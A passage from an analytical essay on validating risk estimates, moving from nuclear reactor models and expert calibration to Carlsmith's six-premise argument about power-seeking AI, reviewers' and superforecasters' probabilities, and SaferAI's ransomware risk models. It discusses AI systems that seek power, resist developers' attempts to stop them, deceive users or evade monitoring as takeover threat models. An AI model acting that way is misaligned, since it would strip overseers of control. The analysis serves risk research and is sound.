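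Siu and colleagues object to all such comparisons because plants differ and have changed over time. Using only the American record avoids some of that problem, but it contains just one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true frequency were 0.00005 per reactor-year, the median of the recent American estimates, there would have been a 17 percent chance of at least one accident in that period. The record is therefore consistent with the models, but it hardly supports them, since it's also consistent with a frequency more than ten times higher.

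The economist Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, uses a longer list of 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one in 1,300, and considers several explanations for the gap between modelled and observed rates. One is bad luck, and Lévêque says that believers in the models could support it with a 1990 study of the Surry plant in Virginia. The study's upper bound was 0.00013 core melts a year, or one in about 7,700 reactor-years, so the observed rate is nearly six times higher. Through an arithmetic slip, Lévêque gives the bound as one in 769, which would put the observed rate below it.

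The other explanations are missing scenarios and wrong inputs, and Fukushima is an example of both. According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the plant's owner had estimated a core damage frequency of about one in a million per year. Its model included only accidents that began inside the plant and treated each reactor separately, assuming that a reactor without power could get it from a neighbour. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside power supply and a tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. Lévêque adds that one set of simulations had estimated that an earthquake above magnitude 8 would occur at the site less than once in 50,000 years, while historians had identified six on that coast since 869.

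Pump records test the lower levels of a model, but the owner's mistakes were mostly judgments made in building the model, and no number of pump records would have exposed them. Siu and colleagues say that the component failure rates in reactor studies generally match operating experience, which is expected because analysts take the rates from that experience. Estimates for whole safety systems also matched reasonably well for four of the five types that the NRC compared, and the fifth had too little data. The test is weaker towards the top of the model, where scenarios may be missing and accidents are rare.

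The final probability for a single plant is practically impossible to test. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 Japanese reactors with American ones of similar type and age. The Japanese models gave an average core damage frequency of about 2.5 in a million a year, excluding earthquakes and floods, and the American ones about 24 in a million. Extra safety equipment explained perhaps a factor of two. Narukawa and colleagues attribute much of the rest to data and modelling choices, and warn against reading the low figures as direct measures of safety. Waiting won't show which figure is right for the Japanese reactors, because the 11 together would have core damage only about once in 3,900 years at the American average and once in 36,000 years at the Japanese one.

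A clean record over a shorter period can be misleading. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". Even if each reactor had averaged one core-damage accident every 1,000 years, there would have been a 72 percent chance of no such accident in that period.

The world's reactors together provide a better test. About 415 are in operation, according to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation. At a rate of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, one should occur about every 24 years, and at one per 100,000, about every 240 years. Regulators can therefore learn within decades that a claim for the whole fleet is badly wrong, but they can't confirm that it is right. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, call experimental validation of such rare, severe risks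 "virtually impossible" in the chemical industry too. Reactor models are easier to test than AI estimates, but by less than people might expect.

### Testing the experts instead

Even when nobody can check an expert's answer to a question, it may still be possible to test the expert on other questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this. Experts answer both the target questions, which are the ones the analyst cares about, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

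Experts answer in the same form as the pipe panel, with a middle value and a 5 percent bound on either side. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, then out of 20 calibration questions, about one correct answer should fall below the lower bound, nine between the lower bound and the middle value, nine between the middle value and the upper bound, and one above it. Suppose the actual counts are four, six, six and four. An accurate expert would do this badly only about 0.6 percent of the time, so the expert's calibration score is 0.006. A separate score for informativeness rewards narrow ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary much more than informativeness scores, so an expert can rarely make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

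*On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes* (Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, 2008) reports calibration scores for the combined estimates of seven panels that studied the consequences of reactor accidents. A score of 1 is best.

| Panel | Weighted by performance | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of radioactive material in air | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Radiation doses inside the body | 0.83 | 0.11 |
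| Uptake by farm animals | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Fallout in dry weather | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Early health effects | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Fallout in rain | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| Uptake by soil and plants | 0.000004 | 0.0000003 |

The soil and plant panel performed very poorly under either method, which Cooke and colleagues attribute to it having only four experts. Performance weighting did better in every panel, but these comparisons are biased in its favour because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them.

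*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* uses some calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. Across 33 later studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, and in 26 when different questions were used. If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins would happen only about once in a thousand times. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those studies were statistically accurate, so testing experts is worthwhile.

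Some experts might score well through luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested this in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019). Using 49 studies, they randomly scrambled the answers among the members of each panel, so that any remaining differences between members were due to chance. The real experts differed by more than chance could explain.

This evidence shows that people who do well on some calibration questions tend to do well on others, but not that they do well on the target questions, which are the ones the analyst needs answered. Cooke and his co-authors call it a "fundamental assumption" that past performance on calibration questions is a guide to future performance. The assumption is reasonable when the calibration and target questions are alike, as when experts predict the spread of a harmless tracer gas and then of a radioactive one. But even in the reactor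 study, the organisers couldn't find plausible calibration questions for a panel on emergency countermeasures, because the subject depended too much on local conditions.

For extinction caused by AI, the analyst could ask about benchmark scores, company revenues or how often models deceive users in tests, but none of these questions requires the expert to predict whether people would lose control of a system more capable than they are. Twenty questions with 5 percent bounds also provide almost no evidence of whether an expert can tell a probability of 1 percent from one in a million.

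### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record would not reveal this last kind of error. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95 percent chance of the better average score.

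The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the test would take around a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score.

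To check the log score, call G's floor ε, which is 0.01. For an event with a true probability *p* below ε, F's expected advantage is

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))

The advantage is zero for all other events, and it averages about ε²/4, or 0.000025, across every event. A single log score has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 20,000 times as large. Averaging *N* forecasts reduces this noise by a factor of √*N*, so reducing it to the size of the advantage takes hundreds of millions of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor ignored constant factors. Including those factors raises the requirement to about 2 billion forecasts for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score.

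But these figures assume that F and G forecast *different* events, so that each has separate luck. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out. They give identical forecasts, and get identical scores, on the 99 percent of events with a true probability above 1 percent. The difference between their scores then has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance that is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead, the mean must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which requires

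*N* = 1.645² × variance / mean² ≈ 10.8/ε²

or about 108,000 forecasts. If all the events have true probabilities below 1 percent, the mean and the variance are both about ε/4, and *N* falls to 10.8/ε, or about 1,080. The Brier score gives similar answers, about 81,000 and 810.

About five of the 1,080 events will happen. F gains 0.005 on average for each event that doesn't happen, or about 5.4 in total, and loses 0.5 on average for each one that does, or about 2.7 in total. F should therefore finish about 2.7 ahead, with a standard deviation of 1.6, which under a normal distribution gives it a 95 percent chance of being ahead. The normal distribution is only an approximation when so few events happen, and a more exact calculation gives 93 percent.

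Larger exaggerations are easier to find. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of a series of independent events whose true probabilities are one in a million. If none of the first 300 happens, the forecaster looks wrong, because there would be only a 5 percent chance of that if 1 percent were right. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". Asking forecasters the same few hundred or few thousand questions about rare events could reveal it. Hardly anyone has done so, and the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions by its organisers' fullest count.

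They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad log score, so someone with a wide range of estimates is safer choosing one near the top. They acknowledge in a footnote that the best choice is the mean of the range. If you think the probability is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5 percent. Kaplan and Garrick used the same averaging to turn a curve of possible frequencies into one probability, though the result may look inflated.

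None of this helps test a probability for a single event that can't repeat. If humanity survives until 2100, the superforecasters who put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent will have assigned 99.62 percent to what happened, and the experts who put it at 3 percent will have assigned 97 percent. That would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be able to score the forecasts. A record on a thousand other rare events would be better evidence, but only if skill at forecasting dam failures or coups carries over to AI. Cooke's method relies on the same kind of assumption.

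### AI forecasts that have come due

Some AI forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set from Metaculus, and by June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear results. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no obvious common cause behind the biggest misses. When forecasters overestimated progress, they tended to miss by a lot, and they had often given at least a 90 percent chance that the result would be higher than it was.

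On the short-range questions of the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers subjects from AI benchmarks to renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The two groups were nearly tied across all of these subjects together, but not on AI. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave them 24.6 percent.

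This record counts against one argument for low extinction estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred the superforecasters to the AI experts because earlier research had found that people trained in forecasting outperform specialists. On AI progress, however, the specialists have done better. But the AI forecasts aren't many separate tests, because nearly all of them depended on how fast AI would improve. Anyone who expected rapid progress did well on most of them, whether or not they understood AI's dangers.

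An invented example shows how far these results can move a catastrophe estimate. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly everything by 2100, and a 2 percent chance of extinction if it did, for a total extinction risk of 0.4 percent. After several years of underestimating AI, the forecaster raises the 20 percent to 80, and the total rises to 1.6 percent. Even if the forecaster became certain that such AI was coming, the total would be 2 percent, still below the tournament experts' median of 3. To go higher, the forecaster would have to raise the 2 percent chance of extinction, and benchmark scores and revenues provide little evidence about that number.

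Milestones can also be poor measures of what forecasters care about. In 2024 the Metaculus crowd gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as doing well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought doing well on these exams would be weak evidence even that AI would replace workers. Questions about how AI systems behave, such as how often they evade monitoring or acquire computing power without permission, would be more relevant to loss of control. A forecaster who kept predicting too many of these incidents would have a reason to lower the 2 percent, or to raise it after predicting too few. How far to move it would still be a judgment, because nobody has observed how often such incidents lead to a catastrophe.

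## AI estimates built from a chain of judged premises

The hypothetical forecaster of 2022 multiplied two probabilities: that people build a very capable AI, and that it then causes extinction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies six. A dozen reviewers and 21 superforecasters later estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, so we can compare many analysts' answers to the same problem, much as we did for the ammonia plant.

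### Six premises and a product

Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that plans ahead has a reason to seek them. If its goals conflict with what its developers intended, it may resist their attempts to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

He estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's potential. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

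| Premise | Probability | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that makes plans with an accurate idea of what gaining power would achieve | 65% | Other people's forecasts and his own |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Reasoning about which tasks need planning |
| 3. Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Arguments about how developers train and test AI |
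| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Expectations about careless developers, competition and weak international coordination |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | A judgment about whether people would correct the problem in time |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A short philosophical argument |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent.

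Only premise 1 draws on anything like data. Carlsmith wrote of premise 6, "I haven't thought about this one very much." For premise 1, he cites a model that compares AI with the human brain and extrapolates trends in AI training. It gave a more than 65 percent chance of "transformative" AI by 2070. He also cites a 2017 survey that asked experts how likely machines were to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066. The median answer was above 30 or above 50 percent, depending on the wording, but it was only 3 or 10 percent when the survey asked about the full automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith thought these answers too inconsistent to deserve much weight.

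He acknowledged that the result was unstable. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He had put the low end at 0.1 percent in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report.

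In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent, but in the note announcing this he didn't say which premises had changed. Raising premise 5 from 40 to 80 percent would have doubled the total. So would smaller increases in several premises, but that would have different implications for what to do about the risk. In 2023, after seeing the superforecasters' lower numbers, he wrote that he had moved somewhat towards them.

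### Twelve reviewers, one structure

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked for reviews and published twelve. The reviewers included philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. Here are their probabilities and Carlsmith's, in percent. The totals are as stated and don't always equal the product of the other numbers.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
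|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | Over 77 |
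| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | None given | 2 |
| Software engineer (anonymous) | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Computer scientist (anonymous) | Over 99 | 50 | None given | Over 80 | Far below 1 | Far below 0.1 | Below 0.001 |

Tarsney's row is typical of the middle of the group. Multiplying 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 gives 3.5 percent. He was less worried than Carlsmith about premise 4 and more worried about premises 3 and 5, and these differences partly cancelled out.

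Soares's total is more than three million times Thorstad's. Most of that gap comes from Thorstad's probabilities for premises 3 and 5. If he had given Carlsmith's 40 percent for both and kept his other four numbers, his total would have been 0.7 percent, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

Apart from Thorstad and the computer scientist, the reviewers' totals range from 0.4 percent to over 77 percent, a factor of about 190. No single premise explains this range. Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's, but their biggest difference on any premise is a factor of five, on premise 3. Lifland's numbers on the other five premises are 1.1 to 2.7 times higher, and these differences multiply to about 15.

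Because the probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, so each premise's contribution to the variation in the product can be calculated. Among the nine reviewers other than Thorstad who gave all six probabilities, premises 3 and 5 each account for about a quarter of the variation, premises 1 and 4 for a little under a fifth each, and premise 2 for very little. If Thorstad is included, premises 3 and 5 together account for about four-fifths.

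The pipe panel and the teams at the ammonia plant also disagreed, by factors of up to 1,000 and 25,000 respectively, so a wide spread alone doesn't distinguish AI estimates from engineering ones. But some of the engineers' disagreements were about facts that somebody could look up, such as the length of a pipe, while the reviewers disagreed about how systems that nobody had built would behave.

They also had much less help than the pipe experts. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form they filled in, asked only for "a loose sense" of their views on claims it described as imprecise. They all had Carlsmith's report, but no equivalent of the pipe panel's practice questions, base cases and shared failure records. The computer scientist may have misread premise 6. One superforecaster later gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness", part of premise 1, could mean two things.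 A more careful procedure would probably have removed some of the spread, but the 2022 tournament, where people argued for months, gives little reason to expect that most of the spread would have gone.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy also gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for a review by superforecasters. Their median estimates in May 2023 were as follows.

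| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's because of the last three premises. They were more confident than he was that people would be able to build these systems, would want to, and would find them hard to make safe. Their estimates imply a 42 percent chance that these first three premises all hold, twice his 21 percent. But they gave only a 0.5 percent chance that the last three would follow, against his 25 percent, apparently because they expected people to contain the problem.

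Premise 6 also accounts for part of the gap, and Carlsmith pointed out that this premise is largely a question of ethics. Someone might doubt it because they think a future run by AI systems could still be good, and a record of accurate forecasts about elections and wars doesn't qualify a person to judge that.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2 percent, a fifth of their stated total. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product of the medians needn't match the median of the totals. But a reader who saw only the six medians could easily have reported 0.2 percent as the group's view.

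### Whether a chain of conditions biases the answer

The reviewers accepted Carlsmith's premises for the sake of the exercise, but choosing those premises also took judgment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently, listing as a separate precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

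Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, thought that using six premises made Carlsmith's estimate too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he pointed out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near one half. Six probabilities of one half multiply to about 1.6 percent, and three multiply to 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it resulted from the form of the argument.

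The multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier premises have come true, but people may find it hard to imagine that they have. Suppose the world is equally likely to be reckless or careful, and each of six steps has a 90 percent chance of happening in a reckless world and a 10 percent chance in a careful one. Considered separately, each step has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6 percent. But the actual chance of all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 27 percent. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably reckless, so the second step has a probability of 82 percent and the later ones about 90. The two pumps that share an electricity supply present the same problem.

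Carlsmith agreed that such correlations matter and said he would like to know what might cause them. He doubted that they were as strong as Soares believed, because he saw no obvious connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon it arrives or how well governments respond. He also argued that some claims really do require many things to happen, and that multiplying the probabilities is right in those cases. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

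Carlsmith had also tried a version of the argument with three premises, which again came to about 5 percent, and one that listed ways for humanity to be fine, which came to 95 percent. Soares was rightly unimpressed by the second, because its probabilities are those of the original premises being false, so the total had to be 95 percent. Carlsmith explained that he meant it to counter the feeling that low numbers are more respectable, whatever the claim.

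Soares wanted to see a chain of conditions for survival instead. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would get a 22.5 percent chance of survival, though Soares didn't endorse those numbers. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions held. If survival is certain when all three hold and has an even chance otherwise, its probability is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or about 61 percent.

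Eli Lifland, the reviewer who gave 30 percent, also worried that readers may consider only whether one AI system would go wrong, when safety requires that nobody anywhere releases a dangerous one. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them did would be 64 percent. Lifland recommended considering which stable, safe situations people could reach. Carlsmith thought this would bring in too many other subjects, such as the misuse of AI and unrelated threats to humanity, but accepted that his report could have stressed the need for a state in which nobody releases such systems.

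A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the six premises describe one scenario on the list. Carlsmith acknowledged that multiplying his probabilities gave only a lower bound, even for power-seeking AI, because somebody might, for example, release a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

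Soares is right that the form can bias the answer, but the reviews don't show by how much. Reviewers who used the same six premises gave totals from almost zero to 77 percent, so the form didn't determine the total. Soares got 69 percent with six premises and 77 with three. In a survey of 42 people for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that adapts Carlsmith's premises, multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent, and asking directly about the catastrophe gave 23.2 percent. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. This suggests the chain lowers the answer by about a fifth or a quarter. The true effect could be larger, because people who answer both kinds of question in one sitting may try to make their answers agree.

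### Five thousand simulations of 42 opinions

The essay's own headline figure was 1.6 percent. The essay was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for changing its views on AI. Survey respondents estimated the risk of catastrophe at any time after the invention of human-level AI, assuming it is invented, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

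The 1.6 percent figure comes from a simulation that picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. One simulated chain might combine the first respondent's view of incentives with the thirtieth respondent's view of alignment. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, because the other answers are at most 1 and can't raise it. About half of the results were therefore below 3 percent, and the essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is that low.

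The simulation shows how widely the products of these opinions vary, which a single average would hide. But its only information about AI comes from the survey answers, and running it more times wouldn't add any. Shuffling the answers also loses information, because a respondent who was pessimistic about one premise may have been pessimistic about the others for the same reason. The simulated "worlds" combine different people's opinions, and nobody has shown that they correspond to ways the world might be.

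The 1.6 percent is also the wrong kind of average. It is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary mean does. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a machine has a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of failing. As with the two pipe experts who disagreed, the right probability for a bet is the ordinary average, here 25 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent. Anyone who used 9 percent would turn down a bet that wins $80 if the machine fails and loses $20 if it doesn't, though the bet would gain $5 on average.

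The essay's own results contradict its headline figure of 1.6 percent. About 5 percent of the simulated worlds have a risk of 50 percent or more. If those worlds really are possible, they alone contribute at least about 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.65 percent, and multiplying the ordinary averages of the six answers gives almost the same figure without a simulation.

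When a reader objected to the geometric mean, the author said there might be no principled reason to prefer either mean and that the spread mattered more. The headline figure rose to about 7 percent when the author removed extreme answers.

The same 42 people's answers therefore produce an estimate of 1.6, 9.65, 18.7 or 23.2 percent, depending on the method used to combine them. Choosing the method is a judgment about how to construct the estimate, and it changes the result by a factor of 14.

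### What the chain does for the estimate

Carlsmith's estimate does poorly on most of the five questions for any risk model. None of its six probabilities came from measurement. Its structure rests on a written argument that several reviewers disputed, including the claim that AI systems with a wide range of goals would seek power. The reviewers' overall probabilities differ widely, and nobody can check the result against a series of similar events.

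More data would help with some premises. Anyone will be able to see whether people build the systems in premise 1 and whether companies want them, which is premise 2. But if both premises became certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stayed the same, his total would rise only from 5 to about 10 percent. More of the disagreement comes from premises 3 and 5. Researchers can study premise 3 by training AI systems and testing whether they seek power in unintended ways, but they then have to judge whether the results will hold for more capable systems. Premise 5 is much harder to study before the event.

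Carlsmith argued that the method let people agree or disagree with him in more detail than a total alone would. The superforecasters' estimates for each premise did show that they were more worried than Carlsmith about the technical problem, which nobody could have guessed from the totals of 5 percent for him and 1 percent for them. A government that wanted to know who was right would learn more from studying how companies and regulators respond to AI accidents than from another forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

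Soares and Carlsmith made even more progress on premise 5. Soares expected people to ignore even a disastrous warning. He cited COVID, which he said cost $10 trillion without leading governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but mentioned Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters after which countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power. They disagree about which reference class an AI accident belongs to, and that is more useful to argue about than whether the risk is 5 percent or 77 percent.

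Splitting the estimate into premises also makes mistakes easier to find. Carlsmith's three-premise version multiplies 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 to get 4.6 percent, while his six-premise version gives 5.1 percent. The shorter version can't be less likely, because its three premises are true whenever all six are. This discrepancy matters little, since it is far smaller than the uncertainty he acknowledged. The gap is larger for Kokotajlo, whose numbers multiply to 44 percent although he gave a total of 65 percent. He may have been allowing for routes outside the six premises or for the bias that Soares described, and a reader can at least ask him which.

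None of this gives the individual probabilities better support. There is more data on failures of a reactor's parts than on failures of whole reactors, but most of Carlsmith's premises describe events as unprecedented as the catastrophe. No AI system has caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, so there is no record of how often people regain control afterwards, and the 40 percent for premise 5 is as much a judgment as a direct estimate of the catastrophe would be.

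## AI risk models that combine measurements with expert estimates

Carlsmith had to judge all six of his probabilities because he was estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Other researchers have started with narrower harms, such as criminals using AI to extort money. Cyberattacks happen every day, so these researchers can take some of their numbers from counts and surveys. They can also measure how well an AI system performs hacking tasks, but they still need experts to estimate how much more damage criminals would do with a system that scores higher.

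### Taking apart the attack instead of the AI

An engineer can estimate how often a power grid fails by dividing it into generators, lines and circuit breakers and combining their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this doesn't work for a modern AI system. The system is a neural network, which nobody can divide into parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways that nobody had listed. Its developers keep changing it through further training, so a fault tree drawn for one version may not fit the next.

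Wisakanto and colleagues keep much of the rest of reactor risk assessment. Their assessors look for hazards in an AI system's capabilities and knowledge, trace how each could harm society, and write down their evidence and assumptions. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they rarely have data for a precise probability. Bands avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 and 10 percent, the chance of all three is anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. The assessor also has to judge which band each step belongs in.

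The research organisation SaferAI avoids part of this problem by breaking down the attack instead of the AI. A criminal who wants to extort money from a company has to break in, run malicious software and find the valuable files, with or without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, covering attacks from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Only one of them, a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, used a panel of human experts.

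### Ten gangs and $102 million a year

In this scenario, a gang of about ten people finds a vulnerable web application at a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang copies the company's data and encrypts the originals. It then demands money to unlock the files and keep the stolen copies private.

Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline, meaning the yearly damage if the gangs had no useful AI.

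| Quantity | Best guess | 90% range | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making such attacks | 10 | 1 to 40 | Calculated from published counts and assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Judged from three rough calculations |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | None given | Calculated from nine judged probabilities |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Calculated from surveys and a payment rate |
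| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Measured by a survey of companies |

The count of gangs starts from LockBit, a supplier that rented its ransomware to about 190 affiliates at its peak. Murray and colleagues assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three largest suppliers and 50 for each of five others, 700 in all. They assumed that 200 of these were skilled ten-person gangs, that 40 percent of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those that do both break in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. The 29 percent comes from a survey. They found conflicting published figures for the share that both steal and encrypt data, so they used the one that was easiest to apply.

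Gangs don't publish their failures, so the number of attempts is even harder to estimate. A calculation based on working days gave about 150 attempts a year. Dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10 percent gave 350, and a guess at how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated gave 400. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, but their own model has a success rate of 6.4 percent. Using that rate in the second calculation would have given nearly 550 attempts, above the top of their range.

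The 6.4 percent is the chance of getting through nine steps:

| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |

These steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. The probabilities are mostly the modellers' judgments, though they considered statistics such as how many companies use monitoring software. One cybersecurity expert then reviewed the finished baseline. Some ranges are wide, such as 20 to 90 percent for running malicious code.

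Multiplying 10 gangs by 200 attempts, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million per success gives $102 million a year. Ransoms make up about $21 million of this. Murray and colleagues scaled the ransom figure up to all ransomware criminals, assuming each earns roughly the same amount, and got about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. Comparing the two totals is a useful check on the product but not on the separate numbers, since overestimating the number of gangs could offset underestimating the number of attempts.

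### From hacking puzzles to break-ins

Murray and colleagues then used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to estimate how AI would change these numbers. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took, from a few minutes to more than 24 hours. BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. Both benchmarks measure an AI's performance on these tasks, but neither measures crime.

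SaferAI had already tested the method on a single step, creating malware and installing it in a large company's systems. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts that a gang without AI succeeds 25 percent of the time. The experts raised this to between 30 and 35 percent for a gang using the AI models then available, and to between 40 and 65 percent for one using a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. They disagreed widely. Seven people answered every question, and the organisers excluded two people's answers because they had misread the question.

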